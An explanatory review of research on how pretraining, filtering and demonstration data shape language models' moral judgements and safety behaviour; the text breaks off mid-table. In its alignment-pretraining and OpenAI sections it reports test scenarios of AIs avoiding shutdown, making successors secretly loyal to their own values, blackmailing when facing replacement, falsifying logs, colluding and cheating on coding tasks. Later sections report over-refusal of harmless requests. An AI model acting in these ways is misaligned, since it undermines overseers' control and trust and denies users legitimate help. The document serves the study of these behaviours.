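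One questionnaire is based on the moral foundations theory of psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues. The original theory sorts moral intuitions into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals tend to put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives value all five about equally. Care and fairness ranked highest in Delphi's answers, and loyalty ranked lowest. On a scale of utilitarian beliefs, its answers agreed with every statement that treated all people's welfare as equally important and with none that justified harming someone for the greater good.

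Its verdicts on particular cases did not always fit this profile. Delphi approved of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, but rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. It also condemned all five harmless but disgusting acts in the test, such as a family eating its dead dog. Fraser and colleagues had expected it to tolerate these, as people whose ethics centres on harm usually do.

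They then tested Delphi on 16 breaches of convention, including covering a chicken Caesar salad in ketchup. Human respondents had rated such acts an average of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 wrong, which supports the complaint that its training data mix moral judgements with other kinds of judgement.

Overall, Delphi's profile resembled that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the group that probably supplied most of the labels. The evidence that the annotators fit this profile is indirect, because none of the datasets recorded their politics. Fraser and colleagues suspect that minority views disappeared when the annotators' answers were reduced to a single label. Under a majority vote, adding annotators identifies the majority view more reliably but still discards the minority view. On abortion, an early version of Delphi returned "It's murder"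 and a later one "It's acceptable", neither of which reflects the division in public opinion.

### The developers' reply

In the journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defend the broad range of labels as deliberate. They cite research in moral psychology according to which no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. This answer is reasonable for ketchup and table manners, but it doesn't cover soy allergies, where the judgement depends on a medical fact.

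Delphi's makers describe it as a model of certain people's moral judgements. They release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its contents, and say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. Talat and colleagues had already rejected an earlier version of this defence. They argue that calling an act wrong is prescriptive, whatever the system's makers intend, and that conflicting judgements are useful in a description of a society but make a set of prescriptions contradict itself.

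The two sides disagree less about shared prejudice than they first appear to. Jiang and colleagues take their method from the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal that one could find the principles behind people's moral judgements by studying many of them. They note that Rawls later added principles of justice that can overrule common opinion. They accept that crowd judgements need this kind of correction and tried two ways of making it.

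Researchers tested Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements, on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them. The researchers then selected about 78,000 queries from Delphi's public website, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and had annotators correct the answers. Adding the resulting 200,000 examples to the training set reduced the failure rate to 0.7%. This suggests that a moderate amount of well-chosen data can reduce errors that remain after training on a much larger set. A comparison with 200,000 ordinary examples would have made the evidence stronger.

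The other method combined Delphi's answers with ten explicit moral rules, such as "do not kill", and searched for the most consistent overall verdict. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult, morally charged queries and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The fall is unsurprising because the Norm Bank's test answers come from crowd judgements, which the method was correcting.

### Model size and human preferences

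The Delphi experiments mainly varied the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) examined model size across 75 configurations of general language models, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Different versions of a model count as separate configurations, as do its modes with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

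The human data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto generated 10,000 similar dilemmas, of which the slower reasoning configurations received 5,000. The dilemmas varied nine factors:

- whether the characters were young or elderly, male or female, of high or low social status, and physically fit or large;
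- whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians;
- whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve or stay on course.

For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much a change in that factor alone shifts the probability of a choice, on average. If replacing elderly pedestrians with young ones raises the chance that a model spares them from 0.4 to 0.7, the effect of age is 0.3. The nine effects form a list of numbers for each model, $m_1, \dots, m_9$, and the human decisions give a corresponding list, $h_1, \dots, h_9$. The distance between them is

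$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

A distance of zero would mean that the model weighs all nine factors exactly as the average participant does. Across the 75 configurations, distance fell with size $S$ according to

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

with a standard error of 0.01 on the exponent. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten therefore multiplies the distance by $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$, a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many parameters, since $1000^{-0.10} \approx 0.50$.

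The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.50, so size accounts for about half of the variation in the logarithm of distance. The exact form of the relationship is uncertain, because a formula in which distance falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size fit almost as well ($R^2$ = 0.47). Larger models also appeared to vary less around the trend, which Takemoto judged by eye from the plot.

Extended reasoning brought models, especially small ones, closer to human preferences. The fitted coefficients imply that it shortens the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9% for one with 100 billion.

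$S$ counts parameters, not training data. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so the study, like other comparisons of released models, cannot isolate the effect of data. The sizes of the proprietary models are also estimates from published literature. Takemoto used release date as a rough stand-in for improvements in data and methods and found no effect beyond that of size. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for such an effect to show.

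It is also questionable whether the human average is the right standard. Fraser and colleagues note that most Moral Machine participants preferred a car to hit overweight people rather than athletes, and argue that nobody should program this preference into a machine. Because physical fitness is one of the nine factors, a model whose choices did not depend on it would be further from the human average than an otherwise identical model with the participants' prejudice. Takemoto accepts that the distance $D$ measures agreement with a mostly Western group of participants, not with a universal moral standard, and that nobody has yet tested whether a shorter distance means better judgement in practice.

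### When larger models move away from people

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found a trend in the opposite direction. Kirgis gave 21 models from six developers 116 short scenarios. Most show a violation of one of six moral foundations, with liberty added as the sixth. In one loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a sample of Americans.

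The models broadly agreed with people about which violations were more serious. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Ratings from the newer and more capable OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were especially far from people's ratings.

This trend rests on weaker evidence than Takemoto's. Kirgis compressed the ratings into two dimensions and read the trend off the resulting plot without a statistical test. Kirgis reports the trend for "almost all" developers in the results, but for every developer in the summary. The human baseline is also uncertain, because Kirgis calls the sample nationally representative, while Fraser and colleagues, who took their convention scenarios from the same collection, describe 330 respondents aged 18 to 40.

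| | Takemoto | Kirgis |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 75 configurations | 21 models |
| Task | Choose whom a car should spare | Rate how wrong an act is |
| Human reference | Moral Machine participants, mostly Western | One sample of Americans |
| Measure of scale | Parameters, some of them estimated | Size, capability and recency, judged from a plot |
| Trend with scale | Closer to the human average | Further from the human average |

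Both findings can be true, because the Moral Machine has no factor for loyalty. A model could learn to weigh the number of lives as people do while growing more tolerant of disloyal employees. Two human averages can also differ, so a model can move closer to one while moving away from the other.

Post-training may also contribute. If a developer trains its models to put honesty above loyalty, a more capable model may apply that standard more consistently and so end up further from public opinion. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty in these scenarios and suspects that post-training explains the differences between developers, but the study cannot show which stage of training caused them.

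### Predicting a judgement and acting on it

Neither study of general models varied the training data, so the Delphi ablations are the most direct evidence here on data scale. They support only the conclusion that more examples and more varied contexts help a model predict the judgements of the people who labelled the examples, with smaller gains as the dataset grows. Larger models can also predict some human preferences better, but whether predictions improve or worsen with model size depends on which preferences and which people are studied.

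Predicting people's moral judgements perfectly would not settle what a system should do. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should conclude if 70% of annotators consider an act right and 30% consider it wrong. It might follow the majority, avoid any act that a substantial minority condemns, or ask the person affected. A larger survey would make the percentages more precise but would not determine which of these policies to choose.

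A system also needs a way to act on its moral predictions. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to guide GPT-2, an older language model, as it wrote short stories. GPT-2 proposed several possible sentences, Delphi scored them, and a program chose the most morally positive one. Human readers rated the resulting stories between 12.1% and 30.5% higher on measures such as care and fairness than those from the strongest alternative methods, with no loss in the quality of the writing. GPT-2 had learned nothing new about morality, and Delphi affected the stories only because the program used its scores to choose each sentence. An ordinary chatbot has no separate program of this kind, so its training must also determine whether it acts on what it can predict about right and wrong.

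## What pretraining text teaches about conduct

Web text includes thrillers about murderous computers, research papers on deceptive AI and news about chatbots. A model that learns to predict this text also learns what people expect an AI to do. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, those expectations can affect its conduct, because it responds as it predicts an AI assistant would. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases where text about AIs that turn against people makes real systems more likely to do so.

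A sentence claiming that AIs deceive their overseers contains no instruction to deceive anyone. But models can absorb such claims in training and apply them in quite different contexts, an effect called out-of-context learning. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, build on a hypothesis about how this happens. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines the one that becomes the assistant. One simple way to write the idea is

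$$p(\text{act} \mid \text{assistant}) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(\text{act})$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that character $k$ performs the act, and $w_k$ is the weight the model gives that character when it plays an AI assistant. Suppose only two characters matter, a schemer who would lie to its overseers 90% of the time and an honest clerk who would do so 5% of the time. If the schemer has a weight of 0.3, the model lies in 30.5% of cases. If the weight falls to 0.05, it lies in about 9%. The model knows just as much about lying as before, but its disposition has changed.

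### Four models and their text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes a direct test of whether text about AI has this effect. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They compared four conditions:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- The filtered model learned from the same text without documents that a keyword list linked to AI or to hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated documents from the remainder filled the gap.
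- A third model received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs that choose a harmful action when the stakes are high. These made up about 1% of its tokens.
- A fourth received the same proportion of documents about AIs that consider the harmful action and reject it.

The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In each question, one action was harmful but had some strategic appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developer's specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values.

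The training documents covered scenarios matching the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them. The table shows the share of harmful choices before and after post-training. After post-training, the models were tested with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

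| Text about AI | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Before post-training, the added alignment documents cut harmful choices by 36 percentage points on the article questions, while filtering cut them by 14. Data scale cannot explain this, since total tokens rose by only 1%. The misalignment documents had a weaker effect, and none on the textbook questions. Perhaps the web text already contained enough examples of bad AIs that the added documents made little difference.

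The textbook results show that the model did more than memorise answers to particular scenarios. But both sets of questions came from the same question-writing model, had the same two-option format and covered similar risks, so the test was only mildly out of distribution. The resemblance between documents and questions may matter a good deal. Fiction about kind and reliable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, worked much less well than the scenario documents. The researchers suggest that this is because many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery, or because a model of this size cannot generalise from a friendly companion to a high-stakes decision.

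The unfiltered model's 45% is also hard to interpret because random answers would score 50%. The researchers presented each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% too. A model that chose by position on half the questions and picked the harmful action on 40% of the rest would score 45%. The unfiltered model showed the strongest preference for one position, although the bias was moderate for most prompts. Some of the fall from 45% to 9% may therefore reflect a better grasp of the questions. Each condition also had only one training run, and the published margins of error cover variation in the prompt but not between runs.

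### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, in which about 7% of the conversations concerned safety, followed by training on preference pairs. The alignment documents still made a large difference. The model trained on them made harmful choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

After post-training, the model trained on misalignment documents made harmful choices 21% of the time, less often than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when that behaviour is common in early training. They saw no such improvement when they added the misalignment documents only near the end of pretraining. Those models made harmful choices 42% to 43% of the time after the same post-training, so the timing of bad examples matters as well as their number.

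The effect of good examples also depended on when they were added. The researchers compared adding the alignment documents throughout training, only during midtraining, and in a further billion tokens of training at the end. The two late versions used about 500 million tokens of these documents, less than a tenth of the full amount.

| When the alignment documents appeared | Before post-training | After, without the instruction | After, with the instruction |
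|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| The last billion tokens | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding the documents in the last billion tokens achieved about nine tenths of the improvement that the full amount produced after post-training, even without the instruction. Adding them only during midtraining achieved about half of that improvement without the instruction and about four fifths with it. This supports the claim that late insertion captures most of the benefit, though the support is stronger for the last billion tokens than for midtraining. Using ten times as many documents added little improvement on this test.

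Late insertion appeals to developers because they can try several datasets on one pretrained model. Each full run in the experiment took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost an estimated $35,000, for a model far smaller than commercial ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changes to pretraining data as potentially powerful but warns that the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

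The alignment documents modestly reduced capability. Average scores on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% in both late versions. Scores fell further on two of the tests, from 85% to 74% on one set of science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. With only one run per condition, it is impossible to tell how much of this was chance.

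For comparison, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, trained without these alignment documents, chose the harmful action 15% of the time without the instruction and 13% with it. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, scored 17% and 8%. These models differ from the experimental ones in many ways, but they show that ordinary training can reach similar scores on this test. The documents helped models that otherwise scored poorly, and the experiment does not establish how much they would help models that already score well.

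### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to use the same documents on a model similar in size to its commercial reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, or about 340 million tokens. A second copy received the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third received none. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

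On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on good examples did best of the three and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also scored much higher than the original models, which left less room for improvement.

OpenAI then ran seven tests in which the models wrote free-form replies. These tests measured, among other things, deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations, harmful advice, and blackmail by a model facing replacement. The model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same on five of the seven. The model trained on good examples did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for long-term human well-being.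 Both matched or exceeded the copy that had received no documents.

In the last group of tests, the models carried out tasks as agents. Some tests tempted them to break rules secretly, and others set coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores across these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on good examples had the best scores on the tests for falsifying logs and for collusion between agents, but the worst score on checking a long document.

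OpenAI suggests that examples of either good or bad behaviour may make alignment more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. This would explain why bad examples sometimes helped. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, misalignment documents throughout pretraining led to fewer harmful choices after post-training. But adding bad examples late there, as OpenAI did in its own work, made the final model worse. OpenAI also says such documents may make models better at recognising tests.

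### Why the two studies diverge

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Alignment documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late versions | About 340 million tokens |
| Stage | Throughout, or near the end | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Post-training | Imitation and preference pairs | Imitation and reinforcement learning on reasoning |
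| Safety training | Yes | None |
| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, free replies and agent tasks |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies used different tests. Where both used the same questions, they found effects in the same direction. *Alignment Pretraining* did not include agent tasks because its models were too weak for them, so its 36-point improvement is weak evidence about whether a model would cheat on a coding task.

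The amount of text is a weaker explanation, since 500 million tokens were enough for a large effect in the smaller model. OpenAI's model was probably trained on more ordinary text beforehand, which could have weakened the documents' influence. Model size could also matter, but neither study varied it while holding the rest of the training fixed.

A later experiment suggests that the effect of such documents depends on the kind of post-training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a game in which a model assigns trading crews to voyages, either by following a charter of fair-allocation rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 26-billion-parameter model on documents about the charter, then on tasks where both policies gave the same answer. When the model learned these tasks by imitation, the documents raised charter-following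 by 34% over a control model. When it learned them by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8%, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning with written reasoning, which is closer to OpenAI's method. The model's advantage in following the charter shrank slightly during this training. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

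The lack of safety training may also have mattered. Minder and colleagues found that values from pretraining affected decisions in moral dilemmas only when the post-training conversations expressed the same character. Nothing in OpenAI's post-training was designed to connect the assistant to the well-behaved AIs in the documents. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has repeated OpenAI's experiment with suitable safety training.

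### A few contrary examples

Baines and colleagues also tested how easily later data can override what a model learns from documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 examples compatible with both following the charter and choosing the cheaper crew. In new cases where these policies conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

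The two-character formula helps explain this. An example shouldn't change the weight the model gives to a fair dispatcher or a profit-seeking one if both would handle it identically, but an example that only the profit-seeker would produce is strong evidence for that character. On this reading, 164 of the examples determined which dispatcher the model imitated, and the other 8,028 provided almost no evidence either way.

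The model still knew the charter's rules and described and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before, but it was no longer disposed to follow them.

Larger amounts of text did not solve the problem. The researchers varied the documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and used several model sizes, but the composition of the later examples consistently mattered more. The documents had no effect on the smallest model (4 billion parameters) at any amount tried, so these effects do not simply fade as models grow. Most conditions had only one run, and the main experiments used one artificial game. Real post-training is much messier than 8,192 ambiguous examples, so a 2% conflict seems quite likely in practice.

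### Starting earlier

In both OpenAI's experiment and this one, the documents came after ordinary pretraining. Minder and colleagues tested whether starting earlier would produce more durable values. They selected about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Half of the selected text was harmful and half was benign. Another model followed a written set of principles to write a short first-person reflection on each document. The reflections added only about 0.55% to the training text.

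One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, and another only during midtraining. All the models then had identical post-training. On moral dilemmas that none of the training had targeted, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one, which did no better than a model with ordinary pretraining. But the late model resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into helping with harm, at least as well as the early model.

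This partly contradicts the finding that adding text late gives most of the benefit. The difference may again come from the tests. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* closely resembled its questions, whereas the dilemmas here were less like the reflections. Adding text late may be enough to change behaviour close to the training examples, while broader changes may require adding it earlier. OpenAI's results fit this pattern but do not test it.

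Starting early gave an advantage of only about 4 points on the dilemmas for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues take the increase to 19 points for the larger model as a sign that early intervention becomes more valuable at scale. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially when the number of parameters and the amount of data both changed. The researchers also inferred each model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the options, because models this small often hedge when they write freely.

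Other work suggests that no single time to start safety measures is best for every purpose. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared starting them after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, with the data sources kept fixed. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often produced the most robust models. Starting immediately worked best when the developer used a method that steers generation towards safe text.

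### Filtering bad text

These experiments mostly add good text, but developers have been removing bad text for longer, usually by scoring documents for toxicity and dropping the worst. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on cleaner text after pretraining made language models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that some prompts could still elicit it.

Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data has its own drawbacks, partly because a model can hardly avoid insults it cannot recognise. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues in which toxicity filters made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas.

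Korbak and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, pretraining with human preferences. A scoring program rates passages by what people are assumed to prefer, and markers record whether each passage is acceptable. The model learns from both kinds of passage, and the developer then asks it to continue text that carries the "acceptable" marker. Maini, Goyal and colleagues note in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that this produced less toxic text than fine-tuning after pretraining in models of around 100 million parameters. However, the model will also learn any systematic error in the scoring program's ratings.

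Maini and colleagues extended the approach to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They used a safety classifier to rate web documents, then had another model rewrite the harmful ones, adding explanations and context. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They also created refusals of harmful requests and educational articles about ethics, and marked harmful passages so that the model could avoid producing similar text during use.

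The combined system reduced the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%. This drop can't be attributed to filtering alone, because the system also used new text and a special method of generating answers. The system may also be less helpful. When Minder and colleagues tested the released model, it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own models.

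### How bad text can make correction easier

Li and colleagues looked more closely at what a model loses when developers remove toxic text. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on a fixed amount of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25%.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model's internal activations are long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space they define. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept $i$ as

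$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. Zero means that the concept overlaps with no other, and one means that it shares a direction with some other concept.

Entanglement makes it harder to correct a model's behaviour without side effects. One way to reduce toxic output is to subtract an amount $c$ of the toxicity direction, $v_t$, from the activations while the model writes. This also changes the strength of every other concept $j$ by $-c\,(v_t \cdot v_j)$. If the overlap $v_t \cdot v_j$ is 0.8, a concept the developer wants to keep shifts by 80% as much as toxicity does. If it is 0.2, the shift is only 20% as much. In a very small artificial model, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern became less entangled as they added examples of it.

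The Olmo results fit this account. Simple classifiers could identify toxic text more accurately from the activations of the model trained on 4chan text. Without correction, more 4chan text made the models' output steadily more toxic. With strong correction, toxicity fell as 4chan's share of the training data rose, up to a point, and then increased again. Li and colleagues included a share as high as 25% to make sure they found the turning point, and they don't recommend using that much.

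Greater variety, including material of low ethical quality, improved the final result here. The improvement depends on the developer applying the correction, and anyone who uses the uncorrected model gets the worse behaviour. The experiment measured offensive language in a small model, and deception may not have a direction that is as convenient for correction. Total data rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the forum's share increased, so the experiment did not hold quantity constant.

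O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behaved harmfully only in a specially marked mode. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice in that mode and tested it outside that mode. Its average misalignment rate on a range of other tests was 17%, compared with 41% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. But prompts resembling those used in training could bring the bad behaviour back, and the result did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Explicitly asking for harmful advice during fine-tuning was simpler and worked at least as well.

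### Filtering and adding together

A developer can also filter text about AI and add good examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, this combination reduced harmful choices before post-training to 4% on both sets of questions, compared with 9% and 6% for added documents alone. After post-training, the difference largely disappeared. The researchers concluded that filtering was not worth its complexity in this setting, but still saw a use for filtering especially harmful text, such as details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

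Minder and colleagues reached a similar result with a different filter. They excluded harmful web documents, about 5.5% of the tokens, from what one model learned to predict. That model did not show the improvement that early reflections produced in choices in moral dilemmas. Reflections on both harmful and benign documents worked better than reflections on either kind alone. Training on summaries instead of reflections did little to help models follow the written principles, so additional text about the same material was not enough.

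Even a perfect filter, if it judges documents one at a time, cannot remove dangers that arise only when a model combines information from several of them. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes experiments in an artificial medical world, where the researchers could define exactly which statements and outcomes were safe. Models trained only on safe text still combined what they had learned into unsafe behaviour. In real medicine, for example, accurate descriptions of two drugs could each be harmless but together let a model work out a dangerous mixture.

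## Demonstrations, variety and reasons

Developers also train models to imitate example conversations that show good conduct. Early results suggested that very few examples were enough. But in later experiments, thousands of correct examples sometimes changed a model's conduct very little, while a much smaller set with better answers changed it a great deal.

### Small sets of good answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) trained GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers to try to change the values it expressed. The two OpenAI researchers first wrote down positions on eight sensitive topics, for example that attractiveness is subjective. A professional writer then answered the questions. Seventy were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten targeted topics on which the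 model had done badly. The answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. No answer was longer than 340 words, so the answers totalled at most about 27,000 words.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. To check whether good prose alone made the difference, they trained control copies on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Human raters, who did not know which model had written which answer, judged how well the answers matched the written positions. The models trained on the 80 examples did significantly better in every category. Their answers were also the least toxic, followed by those of the control models and then the original models. Most capability scores stayed within 1% of the original model's.

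The same 80 examples also had a larger effect on larger models, which fits the idea that a larger model already knows more of what the examples are meant to teach.

The test questions covered the same eight topics in the same format as the training examples, so they were a weak test of how the models would behave on other topics or in other formats. When the researchers asked the models to complete phrases about social groups, some insults disappeared but new stereotypes replaced them. The largest model's most common descriptive word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", and some smaller models still produced words about terrorism.

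*LIMA* (2023) generalised from the success of small datasets to propose the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough for that later training. The LIMA dataset had 1,000 examples, with varied prompts and answers in a consistent style. Olmo 3's developers used over two million examples for their reasoning model, though most were unrelated to safety.

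The hypothesis is plausible for tone and layout. It is less obvious that a model's willingness to blackmail someone is a matter of style.

### Diminishing returns

Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024), in *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, measured how quickly the benefit of extra examples runs out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three public sets of human feedback and tested it at intervals during a single pass through each. GPT-4o judged how often the model's answers beat reference answers. The win rate followed

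$$R(x) = r - (r-a)e^{-bx}$$

where $x$ is the percentage of the dataset used, $a$ is the starting win rate, $r$ is the ceiling and $b$ is the speed of improvement. The remaining gap to the ceiling is $(r-a)e^{-bx}$, which halves each time $x$ grows by $(\ln 2)/b$. With more data of the same kind, the model approaches $r$ but never passes it.

Choosing examples well helped more than adding them at random. A random 10% of a set of about 85,000 examples gave a win rate of 78.7%. A selected 3.5%, about 3,000 examples, gave 84.9% and did better than the full set. On the other two sets, a selected 10% roughly matched the full set. But the judge compared the general quality of answers, and a sample large enough for that may contain no example of a rare ethical problem.

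### Will better models need less data?

Jacob Hilton's essay *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* gives reasons to expect the need for data to fall. Larger pretrained models learn a task from fewer examples, as the PALMS results also suggest. Developers may fine-tune a model in many rounds and need very high-quality data only in the last few. Models could also do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people. In the extreme case, a model would learn everything about the evaluation process from unlabelled data, and then need only a handful of human examples to show that its objective is the result of that process.

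Hilton also gives reasons to expect a continuing need for large amounts of data. Models trained from scratch by reinforcement learning need tens or hundreds of millions of attempts to play simple video games well. Increasing model size may also help only up to a point. In the scaling law for pretraining, the data term $B/D^{\beta}$ does not depend on the number of parameters, so limited data worsens the performance of even an infinitely large model. The formula applies to training from scratch, but Hilton expects some lower limit for pretrained models too.

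Developers might also choose, for safety reasons, to collect more human data even if they could manage with less. A model with exact information about how people evaluate it may be able to exploit the process more easily, and self-supervised methods may be unstable.

In the comments on the essay, one reader hoped to keep human feedback under a few hundred hours. Hilton replied that recent projects had already used thousands of hours, and that developers could probably afford to spend more than 1% of total training costs on such data. Another reader pointed out that Google trains thousands of professional raters with a 200-page handbook to judge search results, a much narrower task than judging conduct.

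Hilton expects developers to combine a small, closely checked dataset with a larger, rougher one. The useful question is then how likely each combination of quantity and quality is to produce good conduct. The essay contains no measurements, but later experiments provide some.

### When correct examples add up to a bad lesson

A set of demonstrations can teach the wrong behaviour even when each one is reasonable. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. In the training examples, the questions were unclear and the assistant asked what the user meant. After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?"

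The examples showed how to handle unclear questions but included too few clear questions with direct answers, so "always ask" fitted them as well as "ask when the question is unclear". Refusals carry the same risk. If every mention of poison in the training data leads to a refusal, the data do not distinguish a murderer's request from a worried parent's. The safety-trained model built by Maini and colleagues, for example, refused about a third of harmless requests.

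Even a small rise in refusals of harmless requests can outweigh a large rise in refusals of harmful ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and extra training raises the refusal rate from 90% to 99% for harmful requests and from 2% to 5% for harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, the model would then refuse 9 more harmful ones and 297 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, but a test made up only of harmful requests would show only the improvement.

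Google DeepMind found that training on synthetic examples sometimes made its models worse at using software tools, because none of the examples included tool use. Mixing in ordinary conversations helped prevent such problems.

The team also built a program that searches whole datasets for patterns that no single example reveals. It found, for instance, that too many answers in the training data opened by validating the user's emotions. Removing those examples and retraining reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of the model's answers. The team had suspected that this habit made the model more likely to confirm a user's delusions, but the model's score on a test for that hardly changed. A model can evidently learn a pattern from its training data without any visible effect on the test its developers are watching.

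### More prompts or more answers

A developer with a fixed budget for human labels can spend it on more prompts or on more answers to each prompt. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared these options in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, using a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept the number of ranked answers constant and trained two models to prefer the higher-ranked ones. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' outputs.

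| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Score, 1.3-billion-parameter model | Score, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
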